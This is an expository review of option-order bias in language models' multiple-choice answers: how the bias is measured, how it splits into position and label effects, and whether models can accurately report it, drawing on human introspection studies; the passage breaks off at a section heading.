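# Can language models accurately report their own option-order bias in multiple-choice tasks?

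## Option-order bias and what it means for a model to report it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People test these models with multiple-choice questions, and other software relies on them to pick from lists, such as which department should get a customer's message or which tool an automated assistant should call next. Option-order bias is the tendency of a model's choice to depend on the order of the answer options. The order shouldn't affect the choice unless it carries information, but it often does anyway. Models can also answer questions about themselves, so we can ask a model how strong its own bias is and then check the answer.

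To check for option-order bias, a researcher could ask a model twice where a traveller would most likely keep a passport during a flight, listing the same four options in a different order each time.

| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | coat pocket | hand luggage |
| B | checked suitcase | seat pocket |
| C | hand luggage | coat pocket |
| D | seat pocket | checked suitcase |

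The model answers "A" both times, so it chooses the coat pocket in the first order and the hand luggage in the second. A user then asks it, "Does option order affect your choices?" It replies that order has no effect, because it judges each option by its content.

The reply may well be false, but it describes a tendency, and one changed answer is poor evidence of that. The model might also have changed its answer if it had seen the first order twice. Testing the reply requires asking the model many questions with the options in several orders, recording its choices, and comparing the results with what it said. The option-order bias found by reordering is the model's measured bias, and what the model says about it when asked is its stated bias.

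A simple measure of option-order bias is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when only the option order changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts by content rather than by letter. Counting by letter would make a model that answers "A" under every order look perfectly consistent, even though it flips on every question because "A" holds different content each time.

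Documented cases closely resemble the invented one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a commonsense question with five options. It answered "hen house". When they rearranged the options in positions A, C and E, it answered "outside of bedroom window".

### Why order can change an answer

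A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers commonly get a multiple-choice answer in one of two ways. They can take whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability right after the question, or they can let the model write an answer, possibly after some reasoning, and read the choice from that. The two methods can give different answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which, where they disagreed, the written answers were more robust to reordering the options. A model's report of its bias might therefore be accurate for its written answers but not for its letter probabilities, so a fair test has to specify in advance which of the two the report should describe.

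Option order can affect a model's answer because most of these models process text from left to right, so each token draws only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) notes that if the options come before the passage they refer to, the model encodes them without information from the passage. Likewise, the model encodes option A without information from the later options, but it can use options A to C when it encodes option D. The model also encodes each token's position, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) traces how reordering the options changes this positional information, then the attention weights between tokens, and finally the answer probabilities.

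In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) altered a small model so that it processed each option using the question and that option's text, but not the other options. Every option also had the same nominal position, so order could not affect the model's answer. Average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, although the model had not been trained this way.

This explains why order can matter, but not why it changes the answers to some questions and not others. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order changes an answer when the model is unsure between its leading options and a preference for certain positions then decides between them. Ok and colleagues found support for the part about uncertainty in 41 models and model versions. Answers flipped mostly on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probability, and the gap between those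 probabilities separated flipping from stable questions fairly well (a median score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the passport example, reordering could switch the answer between a coat pocket and hand luggage, which are both sensible, but it is unlikely to make the model choose a checked suitcase.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models, for each order-sensitive question, whether more than one choice could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes in over 94% of cases. But this is a judgment about the options, and a model could get it right without recognizing that the order had changed its own choice.

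### Position bias and label bias

The model in the example answered "A" twice, which could reflect either position bias or label bias. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or symbol. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that label bias could arise because "A" may be a more frequent token in English than "D", and position bias could arise because the last option in a list is the one the model has processed most recently.

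In an ordinary list, letter and position coincide because A always comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose A, B, C and D 8, 8, 12 and 22 times over 50 questions. The system favored either the letter D or the last position, but it is impossible to tell which from that single ordering. Shuffling the option texts under fixed letters doesn't help either, since D is still last. Separating the two preferences requires changing which letter appears in which position.

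In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate label bias from position bias in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and they removed the letters. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, shuffling the letters lowered their score for how unevenly GPT-3.5 treated the options only from 5.5 to 5.1, while removing them lowered it to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was a primary cause of the uneven treatment and that position bias was present but irregular. But without letters, GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and some of the drop may come from that change in answer format.

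Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters. In one test they reversed the letters and left the options in place, and in another they reversed the order of the options, with each option keeping its letter. A later version of GPT-3.5, again on MMLU, changed its answer on 24% of questions when only the letters moved and on 31% when only the order did. Across three commercial models and six benchmarks, order mattered more than letters in 17 of 18 cases. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured an overall lean toward some letters, while Wei and colleagues counted changed answers. A model can change its answers often and still show hardly any lean if they move toward the front on some questions and toward the back on others.

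Later evidence also shows that an option's position matters even without the usual letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, relabelled the options of a Ukrainian judicial exam with Cyrillic letters and with digits, and the tendency to avoid the first slot stayed essentially the same. In an extreme case of preference without content, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" on 92% of the exam's items when the question was hidden.

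In a self-report, "I tend to pick the first option" and "I tend to pick A" are different claims. They predict the same behaviour when the first option is labelled A, but different behaviour when the letters are rearranged. The model's answer to a vague question such as "are you biased by option order?" could refer to either.

### Three kinds of report

A model can report its option-order bias by making a general statement about itself, predicting what it will do on a particular question, or explaining an answer it has just given. Each kind of report has to be checked against a different measurement, though people tend to treat them as the same.

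Checking a model's general statement about its order bias, such as "order rarely affects me" or "I lean toward the first option", requires measuring the bias over many questions of the kind the statement covers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) provides an example of why the kind of question matters. TypeSafe, the developer of the model Jev, reports that Jev leans toward the first option. In one set of political science comparisons, Jev leaned toward the second option, and in another it showed almost no lean, although order changed its choice about equally often in both sets (8.8% and 8.5% of pairs). If Jev had repeated its developer's description, it would have been wrong about the direction in the first set, whereas the statement "order changes my answer in roughly one comparison in twelve" would have been about right for both.

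To check a model's prediction about one question ("with the options reversed, I would still say hand luggage"), the tester reruns that question with the options in the order named. One correct prediction is weak evidence, so the tester collects many predictions and counts how often they come true. A model can be accurate about its general behavior and still do badly at predicting its answers to specific questions. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single fixed option order misstated the overall abstention rate on a social-bias test by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and an abstention because of option position alone. The statement "order hardly changes how often I abstain" would be true of that model but would not help identify the items that switched.

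An explanation ("I chose hand luggage because it stays within reach") makes a claim about why one answer came out as it did. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at explaining their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that such evidence compares individual reports with effects measured across groups, which cannot establish what any particular person had access to, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. The objection is much weaker for tests of language models, because one can rerun a model with everything held constant except the detail that may be biasing it, and so find the bias in a single case (*Self-Blinding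 and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, 2026). If the passport answer changes with the order every time, then "it stays within reach" is at best an incomplete explanation, because hand luggage also stayed within reach in the first order, when the model did not choose it. If the answer never changes, the order did not affect it, and the explanation does not need to mention it.

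### What would make a report a good one

A model's report of its option-order bias is accurate if it agrees with the measured bias, regardless of how the model arrived at the report. The report is calibrated if the stated rates match the measured rates in size as well as order. For example, a model that states flip rates of 40%, 20% and 10% for three subjects whose measured rates are 8%, 4% and 2% ranks the subjects correctly but is badly calibrated. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks.

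As a working definition, introspection is a report that draws on the model's own internal states rather than on general knowledge about language models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this is enough or whether introspection also requires privileged access. A model can give an accurate report without introspection. The studies above are public, and later models may have read them in training. Such a model could correctly say "yes, language models are known to be sensitive to option order" without using any information about itself.

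A model that says it has no option-order bias is sometimes roughly right. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and measured how much accuracy changed. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap between the best and worst positions reached 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. Models that reason at length before answering were nearly immune. When GPT-5.2 reasoned briefly before answering, its gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 points in Chinese on the same kind of prompt, so a blanket "no" from it would be roughly right only for English.

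### Why anyone would ask

If models' reports of their option-order bias were reliable, asking a model once could replace testing it on many orders. Four options have 24 orders and ten have more than three and a half million, though a test doesn't need to cover them all. Zheng and colleagues used rotations, which need only as many runs per question as there are options. That is few for an exam with four choices, but many for the systems that Liu and colleagues studied, which choose among dozens or hundreds of options and pass the result to other software with no person checking. Liu and colleagues scored a question as right only if the model got it right in every order tested. By that standard OpenAI's Decisions API, a service of this type, kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of the fall occurs because the model had to answer each question correctly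 151 times instead of four, but a developer would still want some warning of it.

Such systems return only a probability for each listed option, so any self-report from them would itself be a multiple-choice answer. Models' answers to questionnaires also depend on the order and labelling of the options, according to work cited in *Don't Ask* (2026). A self-report in this format can therefore be affected by the bias it is meant to describe.

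Option-order bias is also a good test of how far a model's account of itself can be trusted. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) observes that developers may want to rely on such accounts where behaviour is hard to measure, as in long tasks with many steps. Nobody can easily check the account in those cases, but with a handful of options, anyone can measure option-order bias in an afternoon and compare it with what the model reports.

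No published study appears to compare the stated option-order bias of a range of models with their measured bias. Blandfort and Pawar compared predicted with measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback and lying under pressure, but they treated option order only as a nuisance and cancelled its effect by swapping the options. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes closer. It tested three leading models from 2025 on medical questions with a cue toward one answer position. None of the models' explanations mentioned position, but this may not be a failure of self-report. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, none of the models showed a net shift toward it, so there may have been almost no effect to mention. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from analogues, in which models described behaviour other than their sensitivity to option order.

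## How option-order bias is measured

Researchers have measured option-order bias in several ways since 2023, and the same model can look badly biased by one measure and almost unbiased by another.

### The first reordering experiments

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. Because they knew the correct answers, they could look for the option orders that helped and hurt the model most on each question. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra with the options in their usual order, and reordering them could lower that score to 27% or raise it to 80%. On a logic test where GPT-4 scored 92%, the gap between the best and worst orders was still 13 points. InstructGPT's gap on the same test was 74 points.

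These ranges are worst cases. They measure how many questions a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. Someone who shuffles options without knowing the answers won't pick the most harmful order for every question, so an ordinary shuffle would change far fewer answers.

Zheng and colleagues used a simpler method with 20 models, moving the correct answer to the same position in every question and recording accuracy. Two of the models scored as follows on MMLU (in %).

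| Model | Usual order | Correct answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, with the options in their usual order, but LLaMA-30B scored higher when the correct answer was always A. The models' preferences for certain letters explain most of this reversal, since each model scored best when the correct answer was at the letter it chose most often. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%, while GPT-3.5 chose C 32% of the time.

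A model's option-order bias was moderately similar across subjects, but it could change with the prompt. LLaMA-30B avoided C when the prompt contained only the question, but favored C when the prompt also included five worked examples. The self-report "I avoid C" would therefore have been accurate only for the prompt without examples.

### The main measures

In one example, Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. They asked four times, moving every option down one place and the last option to the top between attempts. The model answered "A" every time, so its choice changed from heat to electrical, then solar, then light. These orders are called rotations, and a full set puts every option in each position once.

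Suppose a tester asks N questions with K options each, under all K rotations. The flip rate is then

flip rate = (questions on which the chosen content changes at least once) / N

The radiator question counts as one flip, and so would a question on which only one of the four answers differed. Liu and colleagues use a finer version, the pairwise flip rate, which is the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. Four orders make six pairs, and all six differ for the radiator question, but only three would differ if one answer didn't match the other three.

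The share of choices per position is

f(r) = (answers that fall on position r) / (N × K)

If order has no effect on a model, every f(r) equals 1/K, because whichever option the model prefers spends one run in each position. Ok and colleagues summarize the departure from even shares by their standard deviation, which they call the pooled SD:

pooled SD = √[ (1/K) × Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ]

Other measures use the correct answers. If A(j) is the accuracy when the correct option is in position j, a tester can report the difference between the largest and the smallest A(j), as Li and colleagues do, or the standard deviation:

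RStd = √[ (1/K) × Σ (A(j) − Ā)² ]

Here Ā is the average of the A(j). RStd, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, stands for the standard deviation of recalls, where the recall of a letter is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer has that letter. Calculated from the figures in the table above, it is about 4.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.7 for LLaMA-30B. RStd only works for questions with known answers, whereas the flip rate and the position shares also work for questions of taste or judgment.

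### A worked example, with a check for noise

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 two-option questions in both orders, and the content of the model's answer changes on 18 of them. The tester then asks all 100 again in the original order, and 5 answers differ from the first run. Order can't have caused those 5 changes, since it stayed the same. Many models pick their words partly at random, and hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt. The estimated order effect is therefore 18 − 5 = 13 percentage points.

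With only 100 questions, this estimate is rough. If the two counts vary independently, a 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22 points, and 1,000 questions would narrow it to about 10 to 16. The excess is a difference between two rates, so it doesn't identify 13 particular questions that flipped because of order.

The position shares can be equal despite these flips. With two options, a question flips when the model picks the same position both times. Say it picks the first position twice on 9 of the 18 questions and the second position twice on the other 9. The remaining 82 questions contribute one answer to each position, so the first position receives 82 + 18 = 100 of the 200 answers, exactly half. Accuracy is also the same whether the correct answer is in the first or second position. If all 18 flips had favored the first position, it would have received 118 answers, or 59%, but the flip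 rate would still be 18%.

For two options, we can work out exactly what the excess measures. Let p be the probability that the model chooses a given option in one order, and q the probability that it chooses the same option when the order is reversed.

- Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
- Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order.
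- Subtracting the average of the two same-order rates from the different-order rate leaves (p − q)².

So the excess is zero only if order leaves the probability unchanged, but it can be much smaller than the change in probability. If a model chooses hand luggage 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, the probability changes by 20 points but the excess is only 4 points. The derivation also shows that a tester should repeat both orders. If the tester repeats only one order and the model is split 50–50 in it, the measured excess is zero whatever the model chooses in the other order.

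Ok and colleagues ran a check of this kind on three of OpenAI's models, using 535 MMLU questions and one-letter answers.

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Disagreement, same order twice | Disagreement, two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The flip rates are higher than the disagreement rates because four runs give an answer more chances to change than two. GPT-6 Luna's flip rate suggests that order affects a third of its answers, but its excess is only about 4 points. It is the only one of the three whose excess is clearly above zero. Ok and colleagues repeated only the original order, so the subtraction may hide part of the effect. They also say that the data don't show how much of the flip rate is due to reordering.

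### Two factors in one score

The worked example shows that flips can cancel out in the position shares. Ok and colleagues turned this into an exact formula. Under rotations, a question that never flips contributes one answer to every position, so only the flipping questions can make the shares uneven. Write FL for the flip rate and g(r) for the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on position r. Then

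f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K), and taking standard deviations gives

pooled SD = FL × (standard deviation of g)

The standard deviation of g is the positional skew, which measures how strongly the answers that change with option order lean toward particular positions. The "two factors" in the paper's title are this skew and how often order changes an answer.

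A single score can't show both how often a model flips and how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across positions. For example, one hypothetical model flips on 40% of questions, and its answers to those questions fall on the four positions in shares of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. Another flips on 20%, with shares of 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. If their remaining answers are spread evenly, both models choose the four positions 29%, 25%, 25% and 21% of the time overall. Their pooled SDs are therefore identical, even though the first model flips twice as often.

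When the tester uses rotations, RStd similarly equals the flip rate multiplied by how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies across positions. A low RStd can therefore mean that few answers change, or that many change without favoring any position.

Real models can have a low RStd and still change their answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested two commercial and two open models on 1,140 MMLU questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an RStd of only 0.4 points, but its answer changed with the order on 22.5% of questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an RStd of 5.6 points and a flip rate of 54.7%. When it reasoned before answering, its RStd fell to 0.8 points, but its flip rate was 53.3%, a statistically insignificant change. RStd alone would suggest that reasoning had nearly eliminated the bias. Some of these flips may be random variation that would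 also appear if the same prompt were repeated, but such variation has no obvious reason to lower RStd.

RStd can also be high without any bias if the tester uses only one option order. In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, the model scored each option without seeing the others, so position couldn't matter. GPT-4.1 mini still did worse when the correct answer was D, because of which questions had their answer there. In 41 questions, the correct answer was something like "all of the above", which is hard to judge in isolation, and in 37 of those it was at D. Leaving out these 41 questions raised the model's accuracy at D from 77.4% to 82.6%. Rotating the options avoids the problem because each question's correct answer then appears at every position.

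### What causes the bias

The two factors seem to have different causes. The flip rate rises with uncertainty between the leading options. Ok and colleagues found this link even among questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it, but difficulty remains a rival explanation whenever a model correctly reports which questions flip. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found a similar pattern in Laya, a small model that scores a list of options directly instead of writing an answer. Laya changed its answer on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and 8% in its most confident third.

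Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that when a model was uncertain which of two options was correct, order had the most effect if those options were first and last in the list, and less if they were next to each other near the top.

The positional skew goes with a prior preference for certain letters. Zheng and colleagues described this with a simple model:

probability of a letter ∝ (prior for that letter) × (belief in the content it stands for)

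One correction estimates a model's prior preference for each option letter by asking a small share of the questions, such as 5%, under every rotation of the options. It then divides this prior out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. Ok and colleagues applied this correction to their open models. Answers that changed with option order tended toward the letters the prior favored, and dividing out the prior reduced this skew but hardly changed the flip rate.

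Removing the prior should have made the answers agree in every order if the formula were exactly right and the prior depended only on the letter. The remaining flips may come from errors in the estimated prior, or from preferences that vary between questions, which a single average prior can't capture. Ok and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

They also tried asking each question in one order and its reverse, multiplying each option's two probabilities, and choosing the option with the highest product. This removed about a third of the flips. Both methods lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, so RStd alone couldn't have shown that they had different effects. About two in five of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong.

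A model may pick up part of its position preference in training. Khan and L trained two versions of Laya further on the same new data, one with the options shuffled and one without. The flip rate fell from 25.8% to 7.2% with shuffling and to 11.4% without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional training rather than the shuffling, perhaps because a model that is better at the task less often gives two options nearly equal probability.

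### How many orders an audit needs

Using two orders takes little compute but misses flips that appear only in other orders. Rotations are a common compromise. To check how much they miss, Ok and colleagues ran eight open models on four-option questions in all 24 possible orders. The average flip rate was 37.7% with the four rotations and 47.2% with all 24 orders, but the combinations of model and test ranked almost identically under both measures (rank correlation 0.997).

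Rotations are enough for comparing models, but they can't establish that order never changes the answer to a given question. When Ok and colleagues used another balanced set of four orders, the answer changed on about one in ten questions that had been stable under the rotations. One reason may be that rotation changes an option's position but mostly keeps its neighbors the same. Reversing the list changes what comes before each option, and an answer can be stable under every rotation and still change when the list is reversed.

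Liu and colleagues instead drew a random Latin square for each question, which is a set of K orders in which each of the K options appears once in each position. Khan and L used six random orders for questions with twelve options. Random orders work for counting flips, but they can distort the position shares because an option the model favors may by chance appear near the top more often than elsewhere. With four random orders per question, the pooled SD typically differed from the product of the two factors by about a sixth.

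The ordinary flip rate can only rise as the tester adds orders, because a question has more chances to flip in 24 orders than in four. The pairwise flip rate does not automatically rise in this way, so it is easier to compare across audits that use different numbers of orders. When asking the model about its bias, the tester has to specify which rate is being measured, since "how often does reordering change your answer?" could refer to either.

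### Separating letters from positions

To separate label bias from position bias, the tester has to rotate the letters as well as the options. A question with four options needs 16 runs, one for each pairing of the four option rotations with the four letter rotations, so that each option appears once with every combination of letter and position. The tester then measures label bias by counting how often the model chooses each letter, and position bias by counting how often it chooses each position.

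The two biases may act at different moments. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt examined models' internal states in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* and found evidence that a model first chooses an option's content and then links it to its letter. Position could affect the choice of content, while a preference for "A" could interfere when the model turns that choice into a letter.

Rotating the letters can itself affect the answers, because a list running C, D, A, B looks odd. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. The model's bias score (RStd) also varied with small changes in the labels, from 3.8 with digits to 5.5 with plain letters and 8.1 with letters in brackets. An audit should therefore use the label format that the self-report is about.

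### How large the bias is now

Recent large models show much less bias than 2023 models, at least on English exam questions. The table shows the gaps in percentage points that Li and colleagues found between the best and worst positions on MMLU, both when the models answered directly and when they were prompted to think step by step.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
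| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Increasing model size reduces the gap less consistently than reasoning does. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than the much smaller Qwen3-8B when both answered directly, but a smaller one when both reasoned. The difference between languages can also be larger than it was for GPT-5.2. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The finding that models built for extended reasoning are nearly immune to option-order bias is also based on accuracy by position, which can't detect flips that cancel out.

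Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't always help. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that a given reasoning model shows more position bias on questions where it reasons longer. According to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed, this held in 12 of 13 setups, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. The researchers also cut off the reasoning at various points and let the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that shifted toward the favored position rose from 16% to 32% as the cutoff moved later.

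This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.019 overall on their bias measure, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions where it reasoned longest. A reasoning model can therefore have a low average bias and still be noticeably biased on the questions that are hardest for it.

Reasoning may also fail to reduce order bias on questions without a correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in the economic choices of four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. When the models reasoned before choosing, the estimated bias rose sharply in three of them (in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.17 to 2.63) and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models favored the last answer when judging other models' answers. This effect was much stronger when the task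 was to match human preferences than when it was to identify a factually correct answer. Reasoning can remove the uncertainty that lets order matter by working out the answer to a factual question, but it may not do so for a question of taste.

Bias also remains large in models that choose from a list without writing anything. Liu and colleagues tested ten of these on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Under the same every-order standard, the models kept between 36% and 87% of their average accuracy. Size helped little here, as a model with 27 billion parameters lost only about 3 points less than one with 2.2 billion.

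### When there is little to report

A low flip rate may only mean that the test was easy. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer, since a model can't choose two different options and be right both times. If A is the accuracy over all rotations, this gives an upper limit:

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

When the options are reordered, a model that is 99% accurate on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 4% of them. It might change its answer much more often on harder questions or questions of taste, so its bias on the easy test is a poor guide to its bias elsewhere.

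A claim that the bias is near zero also needs positive evidence, because a test that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a better design for measuring the bias on a law school admission test. It compares each model's accuracy on the original and shuffled options, checks whether the model chooses the letters equally often, and adds an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data rule out an accuracy difference larger than 2 points. Accuracy can stay the same even when the model's choices change, because answers that become right after shuffling can offset others that become wrong. A claim that order rarely changes the model's choices would therefore need a similar test on the excess flip rate.

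If a model's option-order bias really is close to zero, an accurate self-report is weak evidence that the model can detect its own bias. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers changed no more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same, so the statement "order doesn't affect my choices" would fit the measurements, even if the model denied every bias it was asked about. Ranking several such models wouldn't help, because the measured differences between them would be mostly noise. A useful test needs models or questions with clearly different amounts of bias, such as the four models that Hanna and Feng tested on MMLU, whose flip rates ranged from 20% to 55%.

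## Choices influenced by position, and explanations that do not mention it

Psychologists were asking people about their own position biases decades before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two studies of passersby in shops, both presented as consumer surveys. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns laid out in a row. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Everyone said which article was the best quality and then explained the choice.

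Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of the garments. People favored the article on the far right, and they chose the rightmost pair of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

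Choosing among identical stockings is like answering a multiple-choice question whose options are all equally good, which is where order can influence the answer most. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani note in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that people choosing from a row of identical things are said to favor either the right or the middle. So a shopper who knew only that position matters couldn't have worked out which position she favored.

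### Reports based on what seems plausible

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible for a choice of that kind, not by looking back at how they made it. The knit, sheerness and weave of a stocking are plausible reasons for liking it, but its position on a table is not. On this account, people's explanations are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one.

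The account also predicts that people will report influences that didn't exist. In another of their studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report describes both kinds of error, missing real influences and reporting nonexistent ones, across four experiments. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers might have known about the position effect and denied it to avoid looking silly. But embarrassment can't explain why the students blamed the noise, although they may have been telling the experimenter what they thought he wanted to hear.

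A better test is to ask outsiders who have only read a description of the situation. If people's reports come from general ideas about what influences what, these outsiders should give much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson didn't report asking outsiders about the nightgowns or stockings, so the comparison comes from other experiments. In the most detailed one, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of someone applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant or the situation, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how such facts would influence their own ratings.

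| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were nearly useless, and the observers' were about as bad. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, a standard that also applies to language models.

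These correlations are uncertain because each one compares only five averages, one per fact. If we treat the five facts as a random sample, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging also hides what individuals know. If one reader correctly says that the spilled coffee put her off and another correctly says that it made her warm to the applicant, their reports cancel out in the average, as if neither had noticed an effect.

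### Were the shoppers wrong?

Smith and Miller also reanalyzed the data from the counselor experiment. They found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes, and argued that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. They thought that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and that researchers should ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes rather than whether they have any.

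Another of their objections concerns the stockings, and Newell and Shanks restated it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) using a simple decision rule. Shoppers mostly looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair when it is no worse, she ends up with the rightmost pair, because the pairs are identical. Position affects only the order in which she sees them, and her rule is about quality, so she is right to say that she chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one he saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

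If shoppers had followed that rule strictly, they would all have chosen the rightmost pair, but some chose the leftmost. A weaker version fits the numbers surprisingly well. In this version, the shopper keeps a current favorite, compares it with the next pair, and, because the two are identical, in effect picks either one with equal probability.

- The first pair has to win three tosses, so it is the final choice with probability 1/8.
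- The second also has to win three, one against the first pair and two against later ones, so its probability is 1/8 too.
- The third has to win two, which gives 1/4.
- The fourth has to win only one, which gives 1/2.

The shopper chooses the rightmost pair four times as often as the leftmost, despite having no preference for the right in any single comparison. An effect of nearly four to one therefore doesn't require any attraction to the right-hand side, though this doesn't show that the shoppers chose this way.

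Whether this defense works for a language model depends on what the model claims. A shopper who tosses mental coins and says "I compared them for quality" is describing what she did, but she is wrong if she says "I would have picked the same pair wherever it lay". Measuring option-order bias tests the second kind of claim. If a model compared options one after another and reordering them changed its choice, it would likewise be wrong to say "order has no effect on my choice".

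*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, argues that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, which is different from knowing the process itself. That distinction may settle the matter for someone interested in human consciousness, but a developer deciding whether to shuffle the options needs to know what caused the model's choice.

Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, so the tie in the counselor experiment doesn't hold generally. They concluded more broadly that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that such evidence is only as good as the measure of what people know about their decisions, but thought that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence. According to the Wikipedia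 article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

The position of the stockings affected which pair people chose, and people who were asked about it said that it hadn't. The popular version goes further and says that they lacked access to their own decision process, which is still disputed.

### When the answer is always "A"

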